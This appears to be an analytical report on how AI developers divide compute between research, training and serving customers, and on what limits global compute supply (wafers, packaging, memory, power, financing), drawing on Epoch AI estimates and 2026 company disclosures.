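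Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. Tripling post-training compute again would double the compute used for the whole run, and growth would again depend on how many chips the developer had. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5.

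In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. The figure covers both pretraining and post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification from Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish.

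Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the largest training run it knows of. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year after that, they would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, at least 50 times what most 2026 Claude models used.

Kaplan's disclosure is limited evidence about the industry. "Most" allows exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, who replied to the LessWrong post, thinks Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may well have used more compute. Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on McCandlish's remarks. Other companies may therefore need more compute for equally good models.

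Even so, a frontier model does not seem to need five times as much compute as one from the year before. Some developers made their largest training runs that much bigger, but others advanced the frontier without doing so.

Even so, Anthropic needs a lot of compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, at $52 million, would cost about half a percent of that. Kaplan still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and the final training run uses only a small part of the compute that goes into that research.

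### OpenAI's return to pretraining

OpenAI's pretraining figures show how abruptly a developer's priorities can change. In November 2026, its chief scientist published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wanted developers to adopt pretraining loss as a basis for shared safety limits.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln(p), and the overall loss is the average across many tokens. A model that always gives the correct token a 50% probability has a loss of 0.69. If that probability rises to 60%, the loss falls to 0.51.

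For METR, which evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the losses of 13 models on code from OpenAI's own codebase in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The losses fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast.

This is surprising because of how loss usually depends on compute. Researchers have found that it roughly follows a formula like this:

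> loss = E + A ÷ C^α

Here C is training compute, E is the loss that no amount of training can remove, and A and α are constants. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining avoidable loss, so if compute grows steadily, the loss should fall more and more slowly.

Better algorithms have the same effect on the loss as extra compute, so the two can be combined into effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose that OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been growing by 50% a year. For the loss to fall 7.1 times as fast from the same level, effective compute would have to grow by a factor of 1.5^7.1, or about 18, each year. The loss figures alone don't show how much of such an increase came from more chips and how much from better methods.

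The faster fall in loss may also have been a one-off. *gw's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. According to the post, when OpenAI solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use the computing capacity it had built up in the meantime. This seems at least as plausible as a lasting change in the pace of progress. If it is right, the loss should soon start falling more slowly again.

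Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. He infers that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. He also passes on concerns that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text, and that a change in how its models divide text into tokens, made with GPT-4o, could distort comparisons with earlier models.

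*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 had a capability score of 149 and GPT-4o had 127. Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, accounted for much of the difference.

Broad measures of capability did not speed up in 2026 the way improvement in loss did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Loss measures the prediction of one token at a time, so it misses what a model gains by reasoning over thousands of them. If METR is right, some of the progress of 2023 to 2025 required more compute for inference, because models that reason for longer use more of it on every question.

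OpenAI went almost three years with little improvement in pretraining and then improved it very quickly. A smooth line through the largest training runs doesn't show changes like this, so extending it is a poor way to forecast how much compute any one developer will want.

### Whether efficiency reduces the demand for compute

If better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a given model, developers could use either less compute or more. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples. A developer that wants to match last year's model can cut its compute by two-thirds. A developer that wants twice as much effective compute can still cut it by a third. But one that wants five times as much effective compute needs 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7 times, as much physical compute as before. Total demand for physical compute rises if developers want more than three times as much effective compute as before.

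Competition discourages AI companies from cutting their training budgets. If every company learns the same technique, none gains an advantage from it, and a company that cut its budget would fall behind those that didn't. But other factors limit how much compute companies use for training. With GPT-5, OpenAI didn't have enough time or suitable data to use more compute well.

More productive research can also increase the demand for compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which researchers need compute to test their ideas:

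> software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI. If AI tools double the amount of labour and compute stays the same, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Each extra chip also becomes 1.46 times as useful, because more good ideas are waiting to be tested. If the price per chip stayed the same, the developer would want to double its research compute too. The exponents are assumptions, but whatever their values, a company with more ideas will want more compute as long as ideas need testing.

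The best evidence comes from OpenAI's research budget. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including final training runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. That is a projected increase of 80% in the year OpenAI released a flagship model with a smaller training run.

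The $5 billion figure for 2024 assumes that OpenAI spreads the cost of some of its chips over two years. Spreading it over four years raises that figure to $7 billion and reduces the increase to about 30%. If each dollar also bought 49% more computation, OpenAI's research compute grew between 1.9- and 2.7-fold, depending on the period used.

Spending has kept rising since then. According to an estimate by You, total compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. But those totals include the cost of serving customers, so they don't show how much of the increase is due to research.

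Efficiency gains have not reduced the leading developers' demand for compute. But OpenAI's research compute seems to have grown much less than fivefold in 2025, at a rate close to the 2.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI finds in the computing power of newly sold chips. If other developers' research compute is growing at a similar rate, research could keep expanding for years without taking a much larger share of the world's compute.

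## How training and deployment compete for the same chips

AI developers use their chips for more than serving customers. They run experiments, mostly smaller runs that test new algorithms and data, and then the final training run, which produces the model they sell. Some chips generate synthetic data, which is text that one model writes and another learns from. Others run models for the company's own staff, as coding agents or research assistants, and a few run monitors that detect misuse. Some sit idle, as spares or in new racks that aren't running yet.

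Training and inference overlap in this list. During reinforcement learning, a model's attempts at a task are inference, even though they are part of producing the model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which calls for companies to log and publish how they use their chips, counts these attempts as internal inference, along with evaluations and use by staff. Dividing compute between research and development (R&D), including all training, and service to customers avoids this difficulty.

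### Known splits

OpenAI split its compute about equally between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In October 2025, Epoch AI had calculated inference's share at 44%.

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that research compute accounted for about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. The remaining $1.8 billion and $7.3 billion presumably went to inference, whose share of cloud spending would have grown from about a quarter to 45%. The 2024 split is rough because the research estimate depends on how OpenAI spreads the cost of its chips over time.

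Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. Its gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue implies that serving customers cost another $2.7 billion, or 40% of the combined cost of training and serving. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $8.9 billion on compute, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers, as Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

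| Developer and period | R&D | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about three-quarters | about a quarter |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 50% to 56% | 44% to 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most | less than a third |

The two companies' figures are not quite comparable. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI doesn't pay for, and Epoch AI thinks these chips may equal as much as 25% of OpenAI's fleet. If OpenAI uses half of its fleet for inference, including Microsoft's chips would raise the share of compute serving customers from 50% to 60%. Anthropic pays for the chips on which Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer its models. Those chips made up about 10% of its compute in 2025, and excluding them would lower its share serving customers from 40% to about 33%.

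These splits also cover a minority of the world's chips. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 were 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These total about 6.1 million, or roughly 30% of the chips sold by then. Many of the rest run other companies' AI products or systems that recommend videos and advertisements.

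### From training a model to running it

Chips that train a model can usually run it too. How much they could produce follows from the number of operations per token. Running a model with N active parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token. Training takes about 6N, because the computer has to process the token (2N) and then work backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter (about 4N). If the training data contain D tokens, then:

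> training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
>
> compute to produce one token ≈ 2 × N
>
> tokens the same compute could produce ≈ 6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

Training a model takes about three times as much compute per token as generating text with it, whatever the model's size. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so the compute for one such run could instead generate about 45 trillion tokens. If the run took 100 days, the same chips could then generate about 450 billion tokens a day for as long as the company used them for that purpose.

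A developer that has just finished a large training run therefore has enough chips to deploy the model widely, if it doesn't immediately start another run. This capacity also grows with the size of the run. When developers increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, a run with 100 times the compute uses 10 times the tokens. Its chips could then produce 10 times as much text as the smaller run's chips, from a model 10 times as large.

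However, 45 trillion tokens isn't a lot by the standards of current deployment. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was already producing about 19 trillion a day in 2025, so it would have produced that many in less than three days. Later training runs were larger. A run like Grok 4's used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which equals 50 days of inference at OpenAI's 2025 rate of 10^25 FLOP a day.

FLOP differ in several ways that the 3D rule ignores. Reinforcement learning adds compute that D doesn't count. If it uses as much compute as pretraining, the compute for the whole run could generate 6D tokens instead of 3D.

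Long texts have the opposite effect, because they add arithmetic and keep the chips waiting for data from memory. Utilisation is therefore lower when generating text than in training. The earlier training example assumed 40%, while Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30% for inference. Using smaller number formats for inference makes up part of the difference. An H100 training with 16-bit numbers at 40% of its peak does about 396 trillion operations a second. Running the finished model with 8-bit numbers, it does between 99 trillion and 594 trillion. On those assumptions, the figure of 45 trillion tokens becomes a range of 11 trillion to 68 trillion.

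Much of that range depends on how fast users want their answers. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) worked through a hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters on 1,000 specialised chips. If the chips serve as many users as their memory allows, they can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. If the operator prioritises speed, the same chips can run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each, which produces about one-fifteenth as many tokens in total.

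Dean expected leading developers to have chips designed for inference in 2027. These chips would make deployment cheaper but make it harder to move capacity between training and inference.

### Trading training for inference

Training and inference compete for chips, but a developer can also use more compute on one to need less for the other. For example, a smaller model can be trained on more data until it is as good as a larger one. According to a formula that Epoch AI researchers fitted in 2024 to data from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, a model with 35 billion parameters needs about 2.6 times as many training tokens to match one with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training the smaller model takes about 30% more compute (half the parameters times 2.6 times the tokens), but running it takes half as much.

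The extra training takes 1.8 × N × D FLOP, where N and D are the larger model's values, and the smaller model then uses N fewer FLOP for each token it produces. The savings therefore equal the extra training compute after 1.8 × D, or about 2.5 trillion, tokens. At OpenAI's 2025 rate, producing that many tokens would take about three hours. No company with millions of users should serve a large model if a smaller one trained for longer would be as good.

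A developer can also make the opposite trade, training less and having the model reason for longer or try a problem several times, as OpenAI did when it chose a smaller model for GPT-5. In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI reviewed several techniques for making the trade in either direction. Each worked only over a limited range, often about a factor of ten in training compute.

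How should a developer divide its budget, then? Let T be the compute for training, i the compute for each task the model does, and n the number of tasks. In the simplest case, doubling one kind of compute makes up exactly for halving the other, so a given quality requires T × i to equal some constant K. The total bill is T + n × i, and it is lowest when the two parts are equal:

> T = n × i = √(n × K)

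Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, concluded in 2024 that AI companies should spend comparable amounts on training and inference as long as the two can substitute for each other. If a developer spends $80 million on training and $20 million on inference, and 1% more inference makes up for 1% less training, the cut saves $800,000 and the extra inference costs only $200,000. The developer should keep shifting money to inference until it spends the same on both.

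The formula also explains why the two budgets tend to grow together. If people use a model 100 times as much, its developer should increase both training and inference compute tenfold, rather than increasing inference compute alone a hundredfold, because better training reduces the compute per task to a tenth. A developer that wants higher quality (a larger K) should also raise both.

The best split is exactly equal only if the two kinds of compute trade one for one. If it takes 2% more inference to make up for 1% less training, the best split is two-thirds training and one-third inference. In both cases, the ratio doesn't depend on the size of the business.

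The known splits are all within a factor of about three of equality, which weakly supports the theory. The theory covers training one model for a known amount of use, while most R&D compute goes to experiments, whose results may help many later models or none. A company also needs revenue from customers to pay for research, which would keep the two budgets fairly close even if nobody had optimised the split.

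Still, because of the trade-off, some of the chips used for training this year reduce the number needed to serve users next year, so not every chip used for training is lost to deployment.

### Whether research crowds out customers

A developer gains by moving a chip from research to serving customers whenever an extra hour of service would earn more than the company expects to gain from an extra hour of research. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent less than $3 billion on compute to serve customers, so each dollar brought in more than $5 of revenue on average. Yet it spent at least twice as much on other compute, mainly for research.

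We can't tell from the average what the next dollar would have earned. If Anthropic was already serving nearly everyone who would pay its prices, extra chips would have brought in little. If it was turning paying customers away, it gave up revenue for research and must have expected the research to be worth more. Either way, the low share for customers was a choice rather than a physical limit, since on paper Anthropic could have tripled its compute for customers without adding chips by stopping its research.

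When a company chooses to use its chips for research instead of deployment, the users who go without still face a shortage. But that shortage is caused by how much developers value research, which could change much faster than the supply of chips.

Developers value research so highly partly because models become outdated quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, as Azhar (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*. That share doesn't measure how much revenue Anthropic would lose if it stopped developing models for half a year, because many customers who switched to a new model would have kept paying for the old one if nobody had offered anything better.

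But competitors do offer something better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as telling investors that the company will lose to its rivals unless it manages to use AI to improve AI. If the rivals believe the same, each company's research makes research more necessary for the others, and together they may use more chips for it than any of them would want to if the others held back.

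Larsen and Dean propose, for safety reasons, a common limit that would move companies' compute away from research to make models more capable. In their hypothetical example, the share of compute for customers rises from 19% to 51%. The proposal would slow AI development but make more AI available, at least for a time.

Research can crowd out customers only if customers' share of compute also keeps falling. At OpenAI that share rose in 2025, when compute spending outside research roughly quadrupled. At Anthropic it seems to have fallen in 2026, though the figures for the two years come from different kinds of accounts. Even so, Anthropic probably spent about twice as much on compute for customers in the first half of 2026 as in an average half of 2025, while its revenue was about seven times as high.

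Larger training runs may take compute from experiments before they take it from customers. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that developers could keep making their largest runs five times as big each year even if their total compute grew more slowly. For example, a developer might use 5% of its compute for final runs, 50% for other research and 45% for customers. If its final runs grow fivefold a year and its total compute grows 2.5-fold, the share used for final runs doubles each year and reaches 40% after three years. If customers keep their 45%, other research falls to 15%. The developer would then have to cut experiments further, serve customers with a smaller share of its compute, or slow the growth of its training runs. It might well choose to slow that growth, because it needs experiments to find better algorithms.

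### The forecast in AI 2027

The best-known forecast in which research crowds out customers is AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025. Dean's supplement to it estimates what share of its compute a leading developer, modelled on OpenAI, would put to each use. Dean calls this part "a best guess not an informed forecast".

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
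| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

In this scenario, AI systems take over most of the research at the developer in 2027. Running them takes only about 6% of its compute. With so many AI researchers, the developer has plenty of ideas but limited compute to test them, so experiments take 35%. Adding more AI researchers would only lengthen the queue of experiments. Customers get less of the compute because the developer delays releasing its best models, which are more useful to it as researchers.

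Dean's forecast total for 2025 was an average of 1 million H100e over the year. That was close to Epoch AI's estimates, which show OpenAI growing from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million. The spending forecasts were too low. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, against a forecast of $12.5 billion for compute, and has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, against a forecast of $30 billion.

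Dean's forecast of how compute would be divided has been less accurate. He expected serving customers to take 30% of compute in 2025, but at OpenAI it took 44% to 50%. Anthropic's share for the first half of 2026, less than a third, is much closer to Dean's forecast of 28%. Dean also expected training runs to use far more compute than experiments, while Epoch AI found the reverse at OpenAI in 2024. Some of that difference may come from labeling, since a large trial run could count as either.

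The steep fall in the share for customers comes in 2027, so the figures for 2025 and 2026 can't confirm or refute it. They show that at OpenAI the fall would have to start from a higher level than Dean assumed.

Even if the forecast comes true, customers will have far more compute at the end of 2027 than they had in 2024. A third of 250,000 H100e in 2024 is about 80,000, while 13% of 15 million at the end of 2027 is nearly 2 million, or about 24 times as many. Compute for customers shrinks only in the last quarter of 2027, by about 10%, because their share drops from 18% to 13% and the total grows too slowly to compensate. If that decline continued, it would be the squeeze that the hypothesis describes. But it would also require AI good enough to do most AI research, and customers would presumably offer a great deal of money for AI of that quality.

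### Anthropic's pretraining delay

Little is known about how chips are used when a large training run stops or starts late. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment (Amodei, 2026). The passage on the delay, which StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, contains nothing about how the chips would be used in the meantime.

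*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) says that research and development did not stop. Partly for that reason, Lifland's group estimates that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. There is no public information on whether customers got any of the chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes a system that would make this public. Companies would regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and customers, and outside auditors would check the figures.

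## What limits the total supply of compute

Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, roughly three times the total a year earlier. Not all of that computing power was running, because cloud companies need time to install new chips. According to Epoch AI, about 16 million H100e were operating then if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

### How fast the stock is growing

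Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is down from about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since, but Epoch AI doesn't consider the evidence statistically significant. The market may also have been between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

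Growth of 2.5-fold is about what spending and price-performance would predict. The largest cloud and internet companies, known as hyperscalers, have been raising their capital expenditure (capex) by about 70% a year, and a dollar buys about 49% more computing power each year:

> 1.70 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5

Using the 45% growth in price-performance before adjusting for inflation gives almost the same answer. The close match is partly luck, because capex also pays for buildings and non-AI equipment, and hyperscalers aren't the only buyers of AI chips.

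If the stock tripled in 2025, buyers added about 13 million H100e that year. If they add 2.5 times as much in 2026, the stock will reach about 53 million, or 2.7 times its level a year earlier. If additions grow 2.5-fold again in 2027, it will reach about 137 million. The 2026 growth rate is consistent with Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which estimated in November 2026 that computing capacity grows 2.6-fold over a year.

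Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. That one quarter's shipments had more computing power than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

### The leading developers' share

In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's operating compute the leading AI developers used at the end of 2025. OpenAI used 10% to 15%, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. Adding xAI, now part of SpaceX, brought the total to between 20% and 30%. Even with the AI labs inside Google and Meta included, the total was probably under half.

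You's estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable, because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which he converted into a number of chips using the power that Nvidia's servers draw. The compute available to Google's and Meta's AI labs is harder to estimate. The two companies together own about a third of the world's AI compute, but Google rents much of its share to cloud customers, and Meta uses many of its chips to recommend posts and advertisements. You's estimates assume that each lab gets roughly half of its parent company's compute.

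Epoch AI's newer estimates, from September 2026, imply that OpenAI and Anthropic had 18% to 24% of operating compute and all five developers had 38% to 51%, depending on the installation lag. The five therefore probably had less than half, but this isn't certain. You thinks some of the rest runs open-weight models or AI for things like images, biology and robotics.

The leading AI companies' share of the world's compute is growing. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and You thinks Anthropic's is probably growing even faster. As an illustration, he supposes that the two companies have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples. Their share would then grow by a third each year.

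| Year | World stock | The two companies | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 27% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 36% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 47% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 63% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% |

The two companies' share of the world's compute doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. In the sixth year, they would need more compute than the world has. If the world's stock instead grows 2.6-fold each year while theirs still quadruples, they reach 80% in a little over three years, or early 2029. Rapid growth at Google, Meta or SpaceX would use up the remaining compute sooner.

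Until the two companies use most of the world's compute, they can outbid other users for chips. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip makers and data-centre builders expand the total. To keep quadrupling their compute each year, they would need the world's output of new compute to quadruple too. With price-performance growing 1.49-fold a year, capital spending would have to grow 4 ÷ 1.49, or about 2.7-fold, every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030. Spending would rise from almost 1% of world output in 2027 to well over a tenth in 2030. You concludes that this growth would be feasible only if AI had started to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

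He doesn't expect AI progress to stall if spending levels off. If capex stopped growing after 2026 but chips kept improving by 49% a year, the stock of compute would still almost double in 2027, from 53 million to about 103 million H100e, and grow by about 70% in 2028.

### Longer waits for larger orders

The time it takes to add compute depends on how much a developer wants. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lead time between deciding to invest and having working capacity for different sizes of investment.

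| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

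Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to lead times. Epoch AI argued that this would slow growth, because investors would rather see what one step earns before funding the next than commit to a thousandfold increase at once. Longer lead times delay those results. On the trend at the time, a company like OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the delays to push this back to around 2035.

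That slowdown had not happened by 2026. Epoch AI had assumed that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI has since committed to roughly tripling its annual spending. Investors also didn't wait for one generation of data centres to pay off before funding the next.

A long lead time doesn't by itself limit growth if builders start early enough. But if annual additions grow 2.5-fold a year and a data centre takes two years to build, builders must start 6.25 times as much capacity each year as they complete. Underestimating demand can cause a shortage that lasts about two years, while overestimating it leaves them with expensive buildings that nobody needs yet.

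### Chip fabrication

Factories called fabs make the processors for AI chips on silicon wafers, and the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the world's most advanced capacity. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12% of the world's advanced wafers for AI chips. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment used much of the rest. AI chip designers could therefore get more wafers by outbidding other customers, without waiting for a new fab.

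But they can do that only until they have most of the wafers. If AI's wafer use doubled every year and total output stayed the same, its share would rise from 12% to 96% in three years. Output will grow, so the squeeze on wafers as a whole should come later.

The shortage has come sooner for the newest chips. Nvidia's Rubin chips and Google's latest TPUs both use TSMC's 3-nanometre process. TSMC had raised its 3-nanometre output to between 160,000 and 175,000 wafers a month by the second quarter of 2026 but still couldn't meet demand, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). By September, the shortage had spread to the 2-nanometre process, and Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity, according to Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026).

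TSMC has some quick remedies, such as converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production, but its chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects shortages to continue into 2027 and beyond, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*. In remarks published by SemiWiki, Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts", and that more time is needed after construction.

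TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way and plans capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion for 2026, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report on its October earnings call. Its second fab in Arizona should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, and an additional 3-nanometre fab in southern Taiwan should follow in the first half of 2028. Forecasts of its 2027 capital spending range from $75 billion to $90 billion.

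Those forecasts imply spending growth of roughly 20% to 45%, compared with 70% for the hyperscalers. But a fab keeps producing wafers for many years, whereas a hyperscaler has to spend again every year to buy another year's chips. TSMC could therefore increase its output every year even with a constant budget.

### Packaging and memory

A finished AI chip combines processors with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC joins the two on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, using a process called CoWoS. Most ordinary electronics need neither CoWoS nor HBM, so AI companies can't get much more of either by outbidding phone makers. Epoch AI estimates that the four US chip designers used over 90% of both in 2025.

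Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC raised its CoWoS packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. The bottleneck eased during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), although the four designers still took over 80% of the supply.

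The packaging shortage didn't ease for long. In July 2026, Wei described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Other packaging companies are adding capacity, and Intel offers a competing technology. Since TSMC nearly doubled its capacity in a year, the packaging shortage is probably among the faster ones to fix, but demand can grow just as quickly.

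Memory has become harder to get. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and four chip designers bought nearly all of it in the second half of 2025. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines, which are among the most expensive equipment in a chip factory.

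The four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. US export controls eased the shortage for American companies by cutting off China, which had been a major buyer, but they didn't add to the world's supply of memory.

Chip designers can also get more computation out of the same amount of memory. Nvidia's B300 has about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of the older H200 but only twice as much HBM (288 gigabytes against 141). The count of H100e therefore grows faster than the supply of HBM, but this doesn't help as much with work limited by memory.

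### Electricity and data centres

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the power needed for that hardware at over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes. By July 2026, AI was drawing tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's consumption, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A data centre typically needs about twice the power of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling use electricity too.

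Chips are becoming more efficient, but not fast enough to offset the growth in compute. OpenAI's data-centre power rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, while its compute rose about 17-fold. Its compute per watt therefore improved by about a third each year. If the industry's efficiency improves at the same rate and its compute grows 2.5-fold a year, its power needs will grow about 1.9-fold a year. After five years, AI would need about 23 times as much electricity as now, or most of what the United States uses today.

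For the next year or two, the harder problem is getting power to particular sites. Large US power plants have taken two to six years to build, though Epoch AI thinks strong demand from AI companies could keep this near the low end. *The Crossover* (Scenarica, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports that the biggest transformers weigh several hundred tons and take more than a year to make. It gives a 25% chance that supply problems, rather than doubts about profits, will slow the buildout. This is one commentator's guess, but an equipment shortage could leave finished chips without power.

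Developers look for places that already have power or can get it quickly. The Signal (2026) reports that OpenAI will be the only tenant of an 8 GW data centre at a former uranium enrichment plant in Ohio. At about 1 million H100e per gigawatt, the site could hold over 8 million H100e, nearly five times OpenAI's total at the end of 2025.

Builders can complete a one-gigawatt data centre in about 2.1 years, according to Epoch AI. xAI built the first part of its Colossus site in 122 days. Epoch AI also found that the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened in 2024. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, faster than the growth of the world's total compute.

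The largest site's computing capacity may not keep doubling every seven months. The largest known site, Colossus 2, has 1.5 million H100 equivalents. Doubling at that rate from November 2026 would bring the record to about 6 million by January 2028, when Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million. But total supply can grow without ever larger sites, because companies can build many at once.

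### Who pays for it

Hyperscalers used to pay for most of their data centres with cash from their businesses. But their capital spending has grown about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%, so spending was on course to exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Epoch AI made the comparison from the financial filings of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle.

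If both trends continued for two years after that point, capex would be 1.9 times cash flow, and the companies would have to fund nearly half of capex from other sources. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares, and FactSet (2026) describes a broader shift towards debt and leasing. Amazon's free cash flow (what remains after capex) fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026).

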